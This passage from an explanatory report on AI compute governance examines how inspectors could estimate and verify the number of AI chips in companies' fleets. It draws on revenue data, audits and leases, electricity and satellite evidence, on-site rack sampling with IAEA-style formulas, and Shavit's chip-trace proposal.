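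Epoch AI's information on the actual mix of TPU models comes mainly from conversations with TPU experts and analysts. Production tends to switch quickly from one model to the next, so launch dates are useful evidence of which model was being made. But the models for training and those for running finished AI systems overlap, and Epoch AI warns that the true mix could differ substantially from its assumptions.

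To combine these uncertainties, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times. Each run draws a value for every uncertain input, such as revenue, product mix, production cost or margin, from its plausible range and calculates the number of chips. The median result is the estimate, and 90% of the results fall within the published interval. If the input ranges were wrong, for example because every analyst had misjudged Broadcom's margin, more runs would not correct the interval.

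The method also depends on a supplier that sells finished chips and reports the revenue, which makes it much less useful for Amazon. Amazon's design partners reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs, so Epoch AI relies mainly on Amazon's own statement of how many Trainium2 chips it has. An inspector would have to collect separate records of Amazon's payments to the foundry, the memory makers and the assemblers.

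### A test against Nvidia's own figures

The revenue method can rarely be checked against published totals, but Nvidia has released some for its chips. Epoch AI took Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing hardware, divided it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divided each model's share by an estimated price. For Blackwell, the generation that Nvidia began shipping in late 2024, this gave 2.54 million chips up to October 2025, excluding China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said 6 million for the same period, but he was counting the two dies in each package separately, so his figure implied 3 million chips. Epoch AI's estimate was therefore about 15% too low.

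For the previous generation, Hopper, Epoch AI's figure was 4.3 million and Huang's was 4 million. Together, the two generations come to 6.84 million in Epoch AI's estimate and 7 million in Huang's figures, a difference of about 2%. Epoch AI considers the possibility that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, or that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the model assumed. The small combined error is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because Epoch AI had already raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures.

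TPU numbers are harder to estimate than those of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia publishes its computing revenue and often comments on how it divides between generations, but for TPUs Epoch AI has to estimate the revenue, the margin and the mix of generations. A 15% error in the 2 million TPUs that Google receives in a year would be 300,000 chips, and the real error could well be larger.

### More customers and more suppliers in 2026

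Broadcom's revenue has since become a poorer guide to Google's fleet. Broadcom's AI chip sales reached $16.7 billion in the quarter it reported in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026). Custom accelerators made up 73% of its AI revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That is about $12.2 billion in three months, roughly what Google spent on TPUs in all of 2025.

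This revenue now comes from more companies besides Google. Broadcom is also supplying seventh-generation TPUs to Anthropic and a chip called Jalapeno to OpenAI. An error of 10 percentage points in Google's share would change the estimate of its spending for the quarter by $1.2 billion, or 100,000 TPUs at $12,000 each. Prices are also uncertain again because, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom began production shipments of Jalapeno and its latest TPU, the 8i, in the same quarter.

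Outsiders may not know who a chip supplier's customers are. In 2025 Broadcom announced a $10 billion order from a client it did not name. A quarter later, Broadcom CEO Hock Tan revealed that the client was Anthropic and that the order was for Google's TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anyone who had assumed before then that the order was Google's could have overestimated Google's future fleet by several hundred thousand chips.

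Broadcom's revenue also leaves out some TPUs. MediaTek is responsible for the 8t, a sister chip to the 8i, and Reuters mentions a recent custom-chip deal between Google and Marvell. Google's revenue from TPU sales cannot easily be used to estimate the missing chips, because dividing it by the price of a chip would give far too high a count. Haranas quotes Google's cloud chief describing a TPU system as a combination of hardware and software, and the price also covers storage and networking.

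### What financial auditors already check

Large listed companies already pay an independent firm to audit their accounts every year. The auditors inspect samples of equipment to check that it exists, and look through payments made after the year's end for purchases the company failed to record. In the United States, they also give an opinion on the company's internal controls over financial reporting. One could reasonably ask whether this work already verifies the number of chips.

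A financial audit does not verify the chip count closely enough, mainly because auditors look for errors that would mislead an investor. They set a threshold, called materiality, below which an error in the accounts as a whole does not matter. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company that earns $100 billion before tax, that is $5 billion, which would buy about 417,000 seventh-generation TPUs. Auditors use lower limits when they test individual items, and suspected fraud can matter whatever the amount. But even a tenth of the threshold would buy more than 40,000 chips, and Baker and colleagues are concerned with fleets of a few thousand.

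Published accounts also combine chips with other assets, typically in a class such as servers and network equipment. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers do not report how much of their capital spending goes on AI chips. Google spent an estimated $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, about 13% or 14% of its capital spending. Amazon's total includes warehouses for its retail business. Alphabet's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists $1.08 trillion in future commitments, some extending past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. A purchase of 10,000 TPUs for $120 million would be about 0.01% of that sum.

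An operator could hide chips from an inspector without falsifying its accounts. It might correctly record 110,000 chips as equipment, declare only 100,000 to the inspector, and still receive a clean opinion from its auditor, who never sees the declaration. The inspector therefore has to compare the declaration with the operator's asset register.

Companies can choose, or be required, to publish unit numbers in their accounts. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon stated in its 2025 annual report how many units it had produced and sold, but only as a total for all its products. A regulator could require hyperscalers to report accelerators by model. It could also ask the financial auditor to separately check the asset register against supplier invoices, with the allowed error set in chips instead of dollars.

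### Leased chips

A company's asset register lists what it owns, but companies use a growing number of TPUs that they don't own. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Broadcom supplies the chips, has a role in leasing them, and has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for infrastructure.

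Anthropic's own equipment purchases reveal very little about this capacity, because the capacity it leases is on other companies' balance sheets. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's IPO filing names Trainium, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD but gives neither their shares nor the electrical capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

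How leased chips appear in the accounts depends on the contract. The leasing company may keep the chips on its books as equipment, or it may remove them and record the money the customer owes. The customer may record a right to use the chips once the lease begins, or only a monthly bill if the contract counts as a cloud service. An inspector who added up the asset registers could therefore count the same chip twice or miss it. The inspector can avoid both errors by reading the leases and any attached equipment lists. A leasing company has its own reason to keep such a list, since it may need to recover the hardware if the customer stops paying.

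### False records

Baker and colleagues describe a financial audit as a check on whether an organisation's cash flows add up. The cash flows can add up even when the number of chips is wrong. Suppose a design partner delivers 100,000 TPUs at $12,000 each, for $1.2 billion. If the two companies agree to invoice 90,000 chips at $13,333 each, the total is still $1.2 billion. The bank transfer matches the invoice and the price is within Epoch AI's range for that chip, so the payment records would not reveal the other 10,000 chips.

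But to keep the secret, the two companies would also need matching false records from the packaging plant and the memory makers. The operator would need switches, cooling and power equipment for the undeclared chips too. Baker and colleagues suggest that documents from suppliers of this equipment could help reveal hidden data centres.

The usual reply to concerns about forgery is therefore that it takes accomplices in several companies, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues agree that forging documents is harder where whistleblower programmes exist. The argument about accomplices is much weaker when a state helps the firm cheat, and it assumes the inspector contacts suppliers directly. Auditors of the German payments company Wirecard accepted false evidence for years of €1.9 billion in its accounts, which the company admitted in 2020 probably did not exist.

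Disposal records are the easiest to falsify because so few people are involved. An operator could write off 10,000 working chips as scrap and move them to another building with the help of one dishonest recycler, or with no outside help if it destroys its own equipment. The original invoices and factory records would all be genuine. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' rule for broken chips would prevent this by still counting the 10,000 as working.

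Baker and colleagues class financial audits as a supplement to their six layers of verification. They use this category for methods that are too narrow to achieve any of their verification goals or that a determined state could clearly get around, even if inspectors applied them well. The false invoice supports their judgment, because only a count of physical units would expose it. But they point out that attempts to evade a weak method can trigger a stronger one. If an operator has to involve its design partner, a packaging plant and a memory maker in a false invoice, the inspector has many more people to question.

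## Estimating chips from electricity use and satellite images

A running accelerator draws power and gives off heat even if its invoice is false. An operator that hid 10,000 seventh-generation TPUs from its accounts would still need about 20 megawatts to run them, plus transformers and cooling equipment sized for that load. Much of that equipment is outdoors, where an inspector can count it in a satellite image.

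### From megawatts to a number of chips

The calculation starts with the power of the whole facility and removes whatever does not reach the accelerators:

accelerators = facility power ÷ PUE × accelerators' share of IT power ÷ power per accelerator

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power its IT equipment uses. The rest of the power goes mainly to cooling and to losses in the power supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre tracker sets peak PUE at 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators. These values are for hot days, when the cooling works hardest. Google's average PUE over 2025 was 1.09, and an inspector who divided a site's peak power by this average instead of 1.2 would overestimate the number of chips by 10%.

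Accelerators also share the IT power with ordinary processors, memory, storage and network switches. For chips that Nvidia does not make, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's thermal design power by 1.74 to include this other equipment, so the accelerators' share of the IT power is about 57%. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes thermal design power as roughly the most that a chip can draw continuously. The factor of 1.74 comes from the specifications of an Nvidia server rack, so applying it to a TPU is an approximation.

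Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, can serve as an example. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has three working buildings with 79 megawatts of IT power each, and that the newest opened around the end of June 2026. It credits that building with 111,000 H100-equivalents. If all the chips there are seventh-generation TPUs, this means about 48,000 chips, each with a thermal design power of about 950 watts. The calculation then runs as follows:

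| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | Starting figure | 95 MW |
| IT power | 95 MW ÷ 1.2 | 79 MW |
| Power for accelerators | 79 MW ÷ 1.74 | 45.4 MW |
| Accelerators | 45.4 MW ÷ 950 W | About 48,000 |

Because the 950 watts comes from Epoch AI's own result, the table illustrates the method but does not test it.

Every number in the calculation is uncertain, and the errors multiply. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which for this building means 56 to 111 megawatts. If the accelerators use between 50% and 65% of that power, and the power per chip could be 10% higher or lower, the building could hold anywhere from 27,000 to 84,000 chips. Those extremes require all the errors to push the count in the same direction. Independent errors usually cancel to some extent, so a more realistic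 range is 33,000 to 69,000. Most of this uncertainty comes from the power estimate. An inspector who could read the IT power from a meter would narrow the range to between 40,000 and 56,000.

These ranges are valid only if the inspector knows which chip is in the building. Omaha's two older buildings also have 79 megawatts of IT power each, but Epoch AI estimates that they hold only 40,000 and 48,000 H100-equivalents, because they opened in 2024, when Google was installing less efficient TPUs. Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip model from the site's opening date and its own estimates of which chips the company owned at the time. This method is reasonable for a public database, but it would make an audit partly circular, because the inspector would be checking Google's purchases against an estimate of those same purchases.

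Using a single multiplier to convert a site's power into a chip count can add another error. Epoch AI's FAQ puts a site's total power at roughly twice the thermal design power of its chips, but Epoch AI used a factor of 2.5 when it compared AI's power demand with the electricity use of whole regions. The lower factor fits a PUE of 1.2 and the higher one a PUE of 1.4. For a 100-megawatt site with 950-watt chips, the two factors give about 53,000 and 42,000 chips. One older site supports a factor near two. SemiAnalysis believes that Microsoft and OpenAI ran about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips in roughly 19 megawatts of data-hall space in Iowa. That is 760 watts per chip, 1.9 times the A100's thermal design power of 400 watts.

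### Contracted, installed, energised and consumed power

Companies often announce capacity in gigawatts without explaining what they have counted. The same site can have four different figures.

| Kind of power | Meaning | Main evidence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted | The most the utility has agreed to supply | Supply agreement | Construction may take years |
| Installed | What the equipment on site can handle | Permits, satellite images | It may include spare equipment and empty halls |
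| Energised | The part with a live connection | Utility's connection records | A live hall may hold few chips |
| Consumed | Electricity that the site used | Meters, bills | It depends on how hard the chips worked |

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin shows how announced capacity can exceed operating capacity. In April 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the project was coming into operation, but satellite images showed that only part of it was working. In May the company acknowledged to a local newspaper that the site was not yet fully online. Its first facility became fully operational in June, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026), and a second one next to it is due in 2028. A chip estimate based on the announced capacity in April would have included chips in halls that were not yet running.

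Consumed power can instead make a full hall look partly empty. Suppose the newest Omaha building used 50,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. Its average power would be 69 megawatts, enough for 35,000 TPUs at full power all month or for all 48,000 at lower power. An inspector should therefore ask for readings every 15 or 30 minutes. A peak of 95 megawatts, for example, would be too high for 35,000 chips.

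### What an inspector can see from outside

The utility's meter is the best external evidence of a site's power use because another company owns it and uses it for billing. But some sites generate their own electricity. Microsoft's planned campus in Pecos, Texas, which eWeek expects to add about 2 gigawatts, will at first rely on an on-site gas plant. With no grid connection, the inspector would have to estimate power use from gas deliveries or a meter on the generators.

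When it has no meter readings, Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power use mostly from its cooling equipment. It fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a unit's type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. An analyst counts the units in a satellite image, multiplies by the capacity of each, and divides by a factor that accounts for heat from sources other than the IT equipment. To count the fans, the analyst needs an image in which each pixel is no more than 30 centimetres wide on the ground.

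In the two cases where Epoch AI knew the real cooling capacity, the model's predictions were almost exactly right. Where Epoch AI had only another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's prediction was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. These results may overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it to fit the reference data. Judging by product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction.

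The analyst also has to identify the type of cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

An accurate estimate of a building's cooling capacity may still be a poor guide to the computing equipment inside. One of the two cases with a known capacity was a building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model predicted 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document, but Epoch AI's profile of the site lists only 79 megawatts of IT power per building. Spare towers may explain part of the difference. An inspector who assumed that cooling capacity matched IT power would overestimate the number of chips by a factor of more than two.

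Backup generators provide a separate check on a site's power capacity. They usually stand in a row beside the building, and because they burn diesel, most US sites need an air-quality permit for them. The permit lists the number of generators and the power each can supply. Operators often buy enough to run the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that many of the largest AI data centres now have much less backup. Counting generators could therefore underestimate power capacity at the sites that matter most.

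Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Local tax agreements sometimes add details. But plans change after the permit, and local governments differ in what they publish. A substation helps confirm that a large building is a data centre and not a warehouse, and the size of its transformers indicates how much power the site could take from the grid. In China, substations are often indoors, so an analyst may see only the cables coming out.

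Thermal images from drones can help show whether this equipment is running. For example, warm air above only half the cooling units suggests that the other half are spare or that some halls are still empty. Epoch AI uses such images to work out when a site started operating and what equipment it has. But a drone has to fly close to the site, so a foreign inspector would probably need the host government's permission.

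Combining several kinds of evidence can reduce the uncertainty considerably. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, some from direct reports and others from Epoch's own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. If several of the estimates came from the same company announcement, however, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

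An official inspectorate would need to train its own analysts and test them on sites where it already knew the answer, because these methods are not fully public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies but does not publish it.

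### Trainium2: from two sites to a whole fleet

Amazon has provided one of the few public tests of such an estimate. Its figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips showed that Epoch AI's first estimate, 2.5 million, was too high by a factor of about 1.8.

Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has two large sites, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data uses satellite analysis and Amazon's statements to estimate that New Carlisle had 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 500,000 to 1 million. Its estimate for Madison is 320,000, with an interval of 190,000 to 540,000. The New Carlisle interval is narrower relative to the estimate because Amazon had published figures for that site, including a plan for 1 million chips by the end of the year.

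The two sites together had about 1.03 million chips by this estimate. To estimate how many Trainium2 chips were elsewhere, Epoch AI assumed that the two sites held 70% to 85% of the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used, partly because SemiAnalysis had estimated that 15% of Anthropic's capacity was older than the sites. It also assumed that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips, which it calls a rough guess.

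The total is 1.35 million with the highest shares (1.03 million ÷ 0.85 ÷ 0.90) and 2.45 million with the lowest (1.03 million ÷ 0.70 ÷ 0.60). Different guesses about chips outside the two sites could therefore nearly double the total with the same satellite evidence. Epoch AI's current model has a central estimate of 1.9 million and an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure falls near the bottom of the interval.

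If Amazon's figure and the site estimates are both correct, the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips. But Epoch AI may also have overestimated the number of chips at the two sites. Amazon gave only a total, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the error came from the site estimates. An inspector with a declaration listing every site would not need to guess shares, but would still have to estimate the chips at each one.

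Amazon's buildings are also unusually hard to measure from above. Their standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. One such building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but for now an inspector would need a meter or a site visit.

Epoch AI's switch to Amazon's own figure is sensible for a public dataset, but in an audit the inspector has to check the operator's statement rather than rely on it.

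### Microsoft: 10 gigawatts and 2.2 million chips

Estimates for Microsoft's fleet differ even more. The Guardian's *Are Microsoft's AI plans being held back by a shortage of chips?* (17 August 2026) cited internal company documents. According to newmoney's *Microsoft*, a Greek account of the investigation, the documents showed about 2.2 million AI chips installed in Microsoft's data centres worldwide. The company had reportedly aimed for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. It has spent about $280 billion on land, buildings and computing equipment since 2022.

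The Guardian compared the 2.2 million figure with an estimate based on Microsoft's power capacity. Microsoft reportedly told investors in 2024 that it had 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and its later statements suggested that it had added about 5 more. If 80% of the 10 gigawatts reached the servers, they would have 8 gigawatts. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 kilowatts, so 8 gigawatts could run 800,000 servers, or 6.4 million chips.

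Treating all the chips as H100s makes this figure too high. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a newer Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, or at least 1.4 kilowatts per chip. If the whole fleet consisted of such racks, 8 gigawatts would support at most 5.8 million chips.

A much larger problem is that Microsoft also uses its data centres for ordinary cloud computing. Shaolei Ren, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, used the electricity consumption in Microsoft's sustainability reports to estimate that its AI capacity in 2024 was closer to 1.2 gigawatts. Adding 5 gigawatts of new AI capacity would give 6.2 gigawatts, enough for about 4 million chips. Ren pointed out that Microsoft might be right by its own measure but had not made clear what it meant by adding capacity.

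Even the 5 new gigawatts may be mostly for other work. CNA's *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032* cites a September Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were centred on AI chips. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Eyes Massive Data Center Push To Triple Computing Power* adds that a new multibillion-dollar cluster near Atlanta mainly uses ordinary Intel processors.

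| Assumed AI capacity | Basis | Chips at 10 kW of IT power per eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | All the capacity Microsoft had announced | 6.4 million |
| 6.2 GW | Ren's figure for 2024, plus 5 GW | 4 million |
| 2 GW | Bloomberg's report | 1.3 million |

The Bloomberg figure more than closes the gap. At the same rate per server, 2.2 million chips would need about 3.4 gigawatts. Both leaks could still be roughly right if much of the fleet is older chips that use less power. At the Iowa site's 760 watts per chip, 2.2 million chips would need only 1.7 gigawatts. The documents may also include chips in capacity that Microsoft rents from smaller cloud companies, which Bloomberg's figure leaves out. DonanımHaber's *Yavaşlama yok*, a Turkish report, says Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw called Bloomberg's planning figures incorrect.

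Unfinished sites, such as Fairwater in the spring, could explain part of the difference between announced capacity and installed chips. Chips in storage could explain another part. According to Benzinga, Nadella said on a podcast in late 2025 that Microsoft might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" that it could not plug in. Sources inside Microsoft also told the Guardian that the number of AI chips had barely changed over the past year. Another possible explanation is that the documents leave out some facilities that serve OpenAI.

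The Guardian also found that Microsoft had installed fewer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips than expected. In March 2025 Jensen Huang put orders from Nvidia's four largest customers at 3.6 million, and a proportional share for Microsoft would have been about 1 million. The documents showed less than half of that. Most of this shortfall could be a difference in units, because Huang may have counted the two dies in each package separately, as he did for Nvidia's Blackwell total later that year. In that case, the orders came to 1.8 million chips and Microsoft's share to about 500,000.

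Microsoft said the Guardian's estimates were inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions, but did not specify which assumptions were wrong. Non-AI capacity seems the most likely explanation for most of the gap. Without a breakdown of the 10 gigawatts, nobody outside the company can confirm this or work out how many chips are in storage.

The case is only indirect evidence about in-house accelerators, because Microsoft's AI fleet consists largely of Nvidia chips. Business Standard's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026) reports that the company was in talks with TSMC about capacity for more than 300,000 of its next Maia chips, for delivery in 2027. That is equal to about 14% of the chip count in the leaked documents. An error of a few percent in a power-based estimate of the whole fleet could hide a large share of the Maia chips.

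### Using power in an audit

Power data is most useful for finding large sites and setting an upper bound on how many chips can be running there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the cooling equipment at such sites is hard to hide. Epoch's tracker covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch estimates hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (interval 30% to 79%). Epoch acknowledges that there are many sites below 100 megawatts. A fleet of 5,000 seventh-generation TPUs, large enough to concern Baker and colleagues, needs only about 10 megawatts, so finding undeclared sites will also require other evidence.

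At a declared site, the number of chips the power supply can run depends on how much power each one draws, and the operator can set its chips to draw less than their maximum. If each TPU in the Omaha example drew 30% less and the rest of the equipment used as much as before, the building could run about a fifth more chips on the same supply, though each would do less work. The inspector should calculate the limit from the lowest power at which the chips are useful rather than from their thermal design power.

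Electricity use also cannot identify the chips. A megawatt used by TPUs reads the same on a meter as one used by Nvidia GPUs, and a hall full of ordinary servers can use as much as a smaller hall of accelerators. Power density only helps to separate AI halls from ordinary ones, since racks without AI chips commonly use about 10 kilowatts, a tenth of what the Nvidia rack uses. Determining what the chips are computing is harder and needs more detailed measurements.

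An operator could also hide the removal of chips by running load banks, the large electric heaters that data centres use to test their power systems. If load banks replaced 48,000 TPUs in a building, the meter and the thermal images might look normal. Running a 95-megawatt load would cost about $50 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. A determined operator could afford that, since the chips themselves would have cost about $576 million, but a visitor to the hall would notice the swap immediately.

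Stored chips use no power, so their owner would not need to disguise them. The Nvidia rack with 72 chips takes up about half a square metre of floor space. At that density, 48,000 chips would fit into about 330 square metres, before allowing for packaging and aisles. An ordinary warehouse with no substation or outdoor cooling equipment could hold them.

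## Counting and identifying chips on site

An inspector in the data hall can see whether a rack holds TPUs, ordinary servers or electric heaters. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such physical inspections immediately if they agreed on access. In late 2024 they expected it to take at least two more years before chips could securely report their own location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The inspector therefore has to decide how many racks to open and what equipment to leave in the building between visits.

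### A visit, step by step

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an inspection procedure for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. The procedure is meant to check that chips sold abroad are still where the buyer said they would be, but most of it would also work for in-house chips.

Before the visit, the operator sends an inventory, a rack map and receiving logs showing when the chips arrived. For an in-house fleet, the inventory should list every chip by hall, rack and position, with its model, serial number and ECID. The operator should also send a hash of the inventory so that the inspectors can detect later edits. Avellar and Grunewald add that the operator should name in advance the staff who will accompany the inspectors.

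On arrival, the inspectors check people's identities. From then until the visit ends, no board may enter or leave the building or change racks, though the machines can keep running. Once this freeze is in place, the inspectors draw a random sample of racks from the inventory. If they announced the sample a week earlier, the operator would need genuine chips only in those racks. For the same reason, the inspectors should name the racks a few at a time.

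At each rack, the inspectors compare its position with the map, count the trays and boards, and read the serial numbers. They also read the ECIDs of some or all of the chips through the test port, using their own equipment. They photograph what they find, compare it with the inventory and ask the operator to explain any differences. If the rack passes, they can close it with a numbered seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. At the end, they lift the freeze and write a report that lists the chips checked and any differences they could not resolve.

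Some of these checks interrupt the rack's work.

| Check | Can the rack keep working? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Count racks and trays, read outside labels | Yes | Missing racks, empty positions |
| Measure the rack's power and heat | Yes | Dummies without power |
| Pull out a tray, count chips, read board labels | No | Missing boards, empty shells |
| Read ECIDs through the test port | Usually not, though the chips need power | Swapped labels |
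| Run a timed calculation | No | Broken or slower chips |
| Open a chip and examine its fuses | No, and the chip is lost | A false ECID |

The operator may need time to move a job to other machines before the inspectors can open a rack. An inspector should stay with the rack during that time, because somebody could otherwise swap its contents.

Inspections take up little of the operator's computing time. Suppose an operator has 1 million chips, the inspectors open 296 racks of 64 chips, and each rack is idle for two hours. The operator loses about 38,000 of the 8.76 billion chip-hours its fleet has in a year, or about 0.0004%. Even if each idle rack stopped a job running on 100 racks, the loss would be about 0.04%.

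### How many racks to open

The number of racks to open depends on how many false ones the inspector wants to be able to detect. A rack is false if it is missing or does not hold the chips on the inventory. Let N be the number of racks on the inventory, D the number of false ones, and n the number in the sample. Any particular false rack has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all D of them is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. The inspector chooses an acceptable value for this risk, β, and solves for n:

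n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear facilities since 1962, uses the same rule for containers of nuclear material. The IAEA (2022) gives it as the basic sampling formula in its safeguards glossary. The rule is an approximation. The exact risk of missing every false rack is the product of D factors, from 1 − n/N to 1 − n/(N − D + 1). Replacing the different denominators with their average gives a slightly better rule:

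n ≈ (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/D))

One million chips in racks of 64 fill 15,625 racks. If 1% of the racks are false, D is about 156. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, β is 0.05 and β^(1/156) is about 0.981, so the inspector has to open about 15,547.5 × 0.01902, or 296 racks. If only 0.1% are false, D is about 16 and the inspector has to open about 2,670.

| False chips | False racks | Racks to open for 50% detection | For 90% | For 95% |
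|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 156 | 69 | 228 | 296 |
| About 5,000 | 78 | 138 | 454 | 588 |
| About 1,000 | 16 | 663 | 2,094 | 2,667 |

The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case. A low probability can be enough if inspectors return often. Four visits, each with a 50% chance of detection, give a combined chance of about 94%, provided that inspectors draw a new sample each time and the false racks remain false between visits.

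The sample has to grow with the fleet if the inspector wants to detect a fixed number of false chips. To detect 5,000 false chips in a fleet of 4 million, the inspector has to sample about 2,350 racks instead of 588. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the fleet. If they are right, an inspector cannot rely on the 1% standard as the fleet grows.

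Inspectors do not have to read all 64 chips in every rack. If 1% of the chips are false, reading one randomly chosen chip in each of 296 racks gives about a 95% chance of finding a false one, whether the false chips fill whole racks or are scattered. If they are scattered, inspectors can check fewer racks by reading every chip in each. If the operator had removed four chips from each of 2,500 racks, fully checking 18 racks would give the same chance of detection.

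### Why each site needs its own sample

False racks are unlikely to be spread evenly, because emptying one hall is easier than taking a few racks from every building. A random sample from the whole inventory can still find them, but only if the inspectors visit every site with racks in the sample.

Suppose the 15,625 racks are split equally among 25 sites, and all 156 false racks are at one of them. Inspectors who visited only five random sites to save on travel would have a 20% chance of finding the false racks, even if they opened every rack at those sites. If they instead opened 11 racks at each of the 25 sites, 275 in total, their chance of detection would be about 96%. It would be about 94% if the false racks were spread evenly across the sites.

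Small sites are easy to miss in a sample from the whole fleet. A sample of 296 racks has only a 26% chance of including any from a site with 16 racks, so an operator could invent the whole site and probably go undetected. To prevent this, inspectors need a minimum sample for every site, and they may count all the racks at the smallest ones.

Reaching a conclusion about each site separately takes far more work. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of six false racks among 625, inspectors would need to open about 245. At 25 sites, that comes to more than 6,000 racks. An inspectorate could reserve this much checking for sites where other evidence, such as electricity use, did not match the declaration.

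### Shavit's proposal for sampling chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes random chip inspections to find out whether anyone has used the chips for a forbidden training run, which is harder than counting them. The method requires software in each chip. At random times, the chip would copy the part of the AI model in its memory to the operator's storage and keep a hash of the copy. An inspector who later found the hash could ask the operator for the training records that explained it. Finding one chip from a large forbidden run could be enough to expose the run.

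Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the number of operations in the training run, a is the number of operations a chip can do in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. H ÷ (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could do the training. Dividing that by C, the number of chips the operator owns, gives the share of the fleet needed. Each chip saves f traces a day on average, and the monitoring period is Tm days long, so 1 − e^(−f × Tm) is the chance that a chip saved at least one trace in that time. With one trace every ten days and a 30-day period, this chance is 95%.

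Larger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit calculates that an inspector would need to check 771 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. For a run about 13 times larger, the number falls to 60. If the world had 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, detecting the smaller run anywhere would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Nobody has tested the assumed inspection rate in a working data centre.

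Without on-chip mechanisms, chips save no traces, so f in the formula is zero. The chance of finding a trace is then also zero, however many chips auditors sample. Auditors cannot tell by looking at a chip which program it ran last month. Saved traces, the signed software that creates them and any remote reports from the chip are all on-chip mechanisms, so an audit without them has to find out how chips were used in some other way.

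Other parts of Shavit's proposal need no such functions. He suggests a directory of chip owners, which inspectors would test by asking to see chips with randomly chosen serial numbers. A match would show that the operator still has that chip. An operator that did not want inspectors in its data centre could remove any storage devices that held secrets and send the chips to a neutral site.

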